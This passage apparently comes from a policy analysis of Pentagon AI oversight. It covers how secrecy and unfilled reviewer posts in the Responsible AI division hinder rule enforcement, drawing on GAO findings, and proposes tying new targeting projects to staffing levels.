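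Because of secrecy, outsiders often cannot tell whether a rule applied. GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies list their uses of AI. GAO reported in 2022 that an earlier internal list left out classified work. Secrecy also hinders people who want to comply. A Marine Corps official said in the 2025 survey that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. An Air Force official reported that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. Auditors cannot sample exempt projects at random without a list of them. A complete classified list, open to cleared auditors, would solve part of the problem without revealing anything to an enemy.

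Unfilled posts can keep a rule from being applied even when no one decides to break it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division has three people for 378 known projects, or one for every 126. If it filled all ten posts, each person would still have about 38. The division does not expect to hire while it restructures, and the wider shortage of AI staff is hard to measure. GAO had advised the Pentagon to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to finish labelling the jobs by September 2026 but warned that it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had given no further update.

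A department could discourage vacancies by barring new targeting projects when, for example, fewer than seven of the ten review posts are held by qualified people. Leaders who want to move quickly would then have a reason to hire reviewers, because vacancies would delay their projects. The rule would need to define "qualified", or they would fill the posts with whoever was available.
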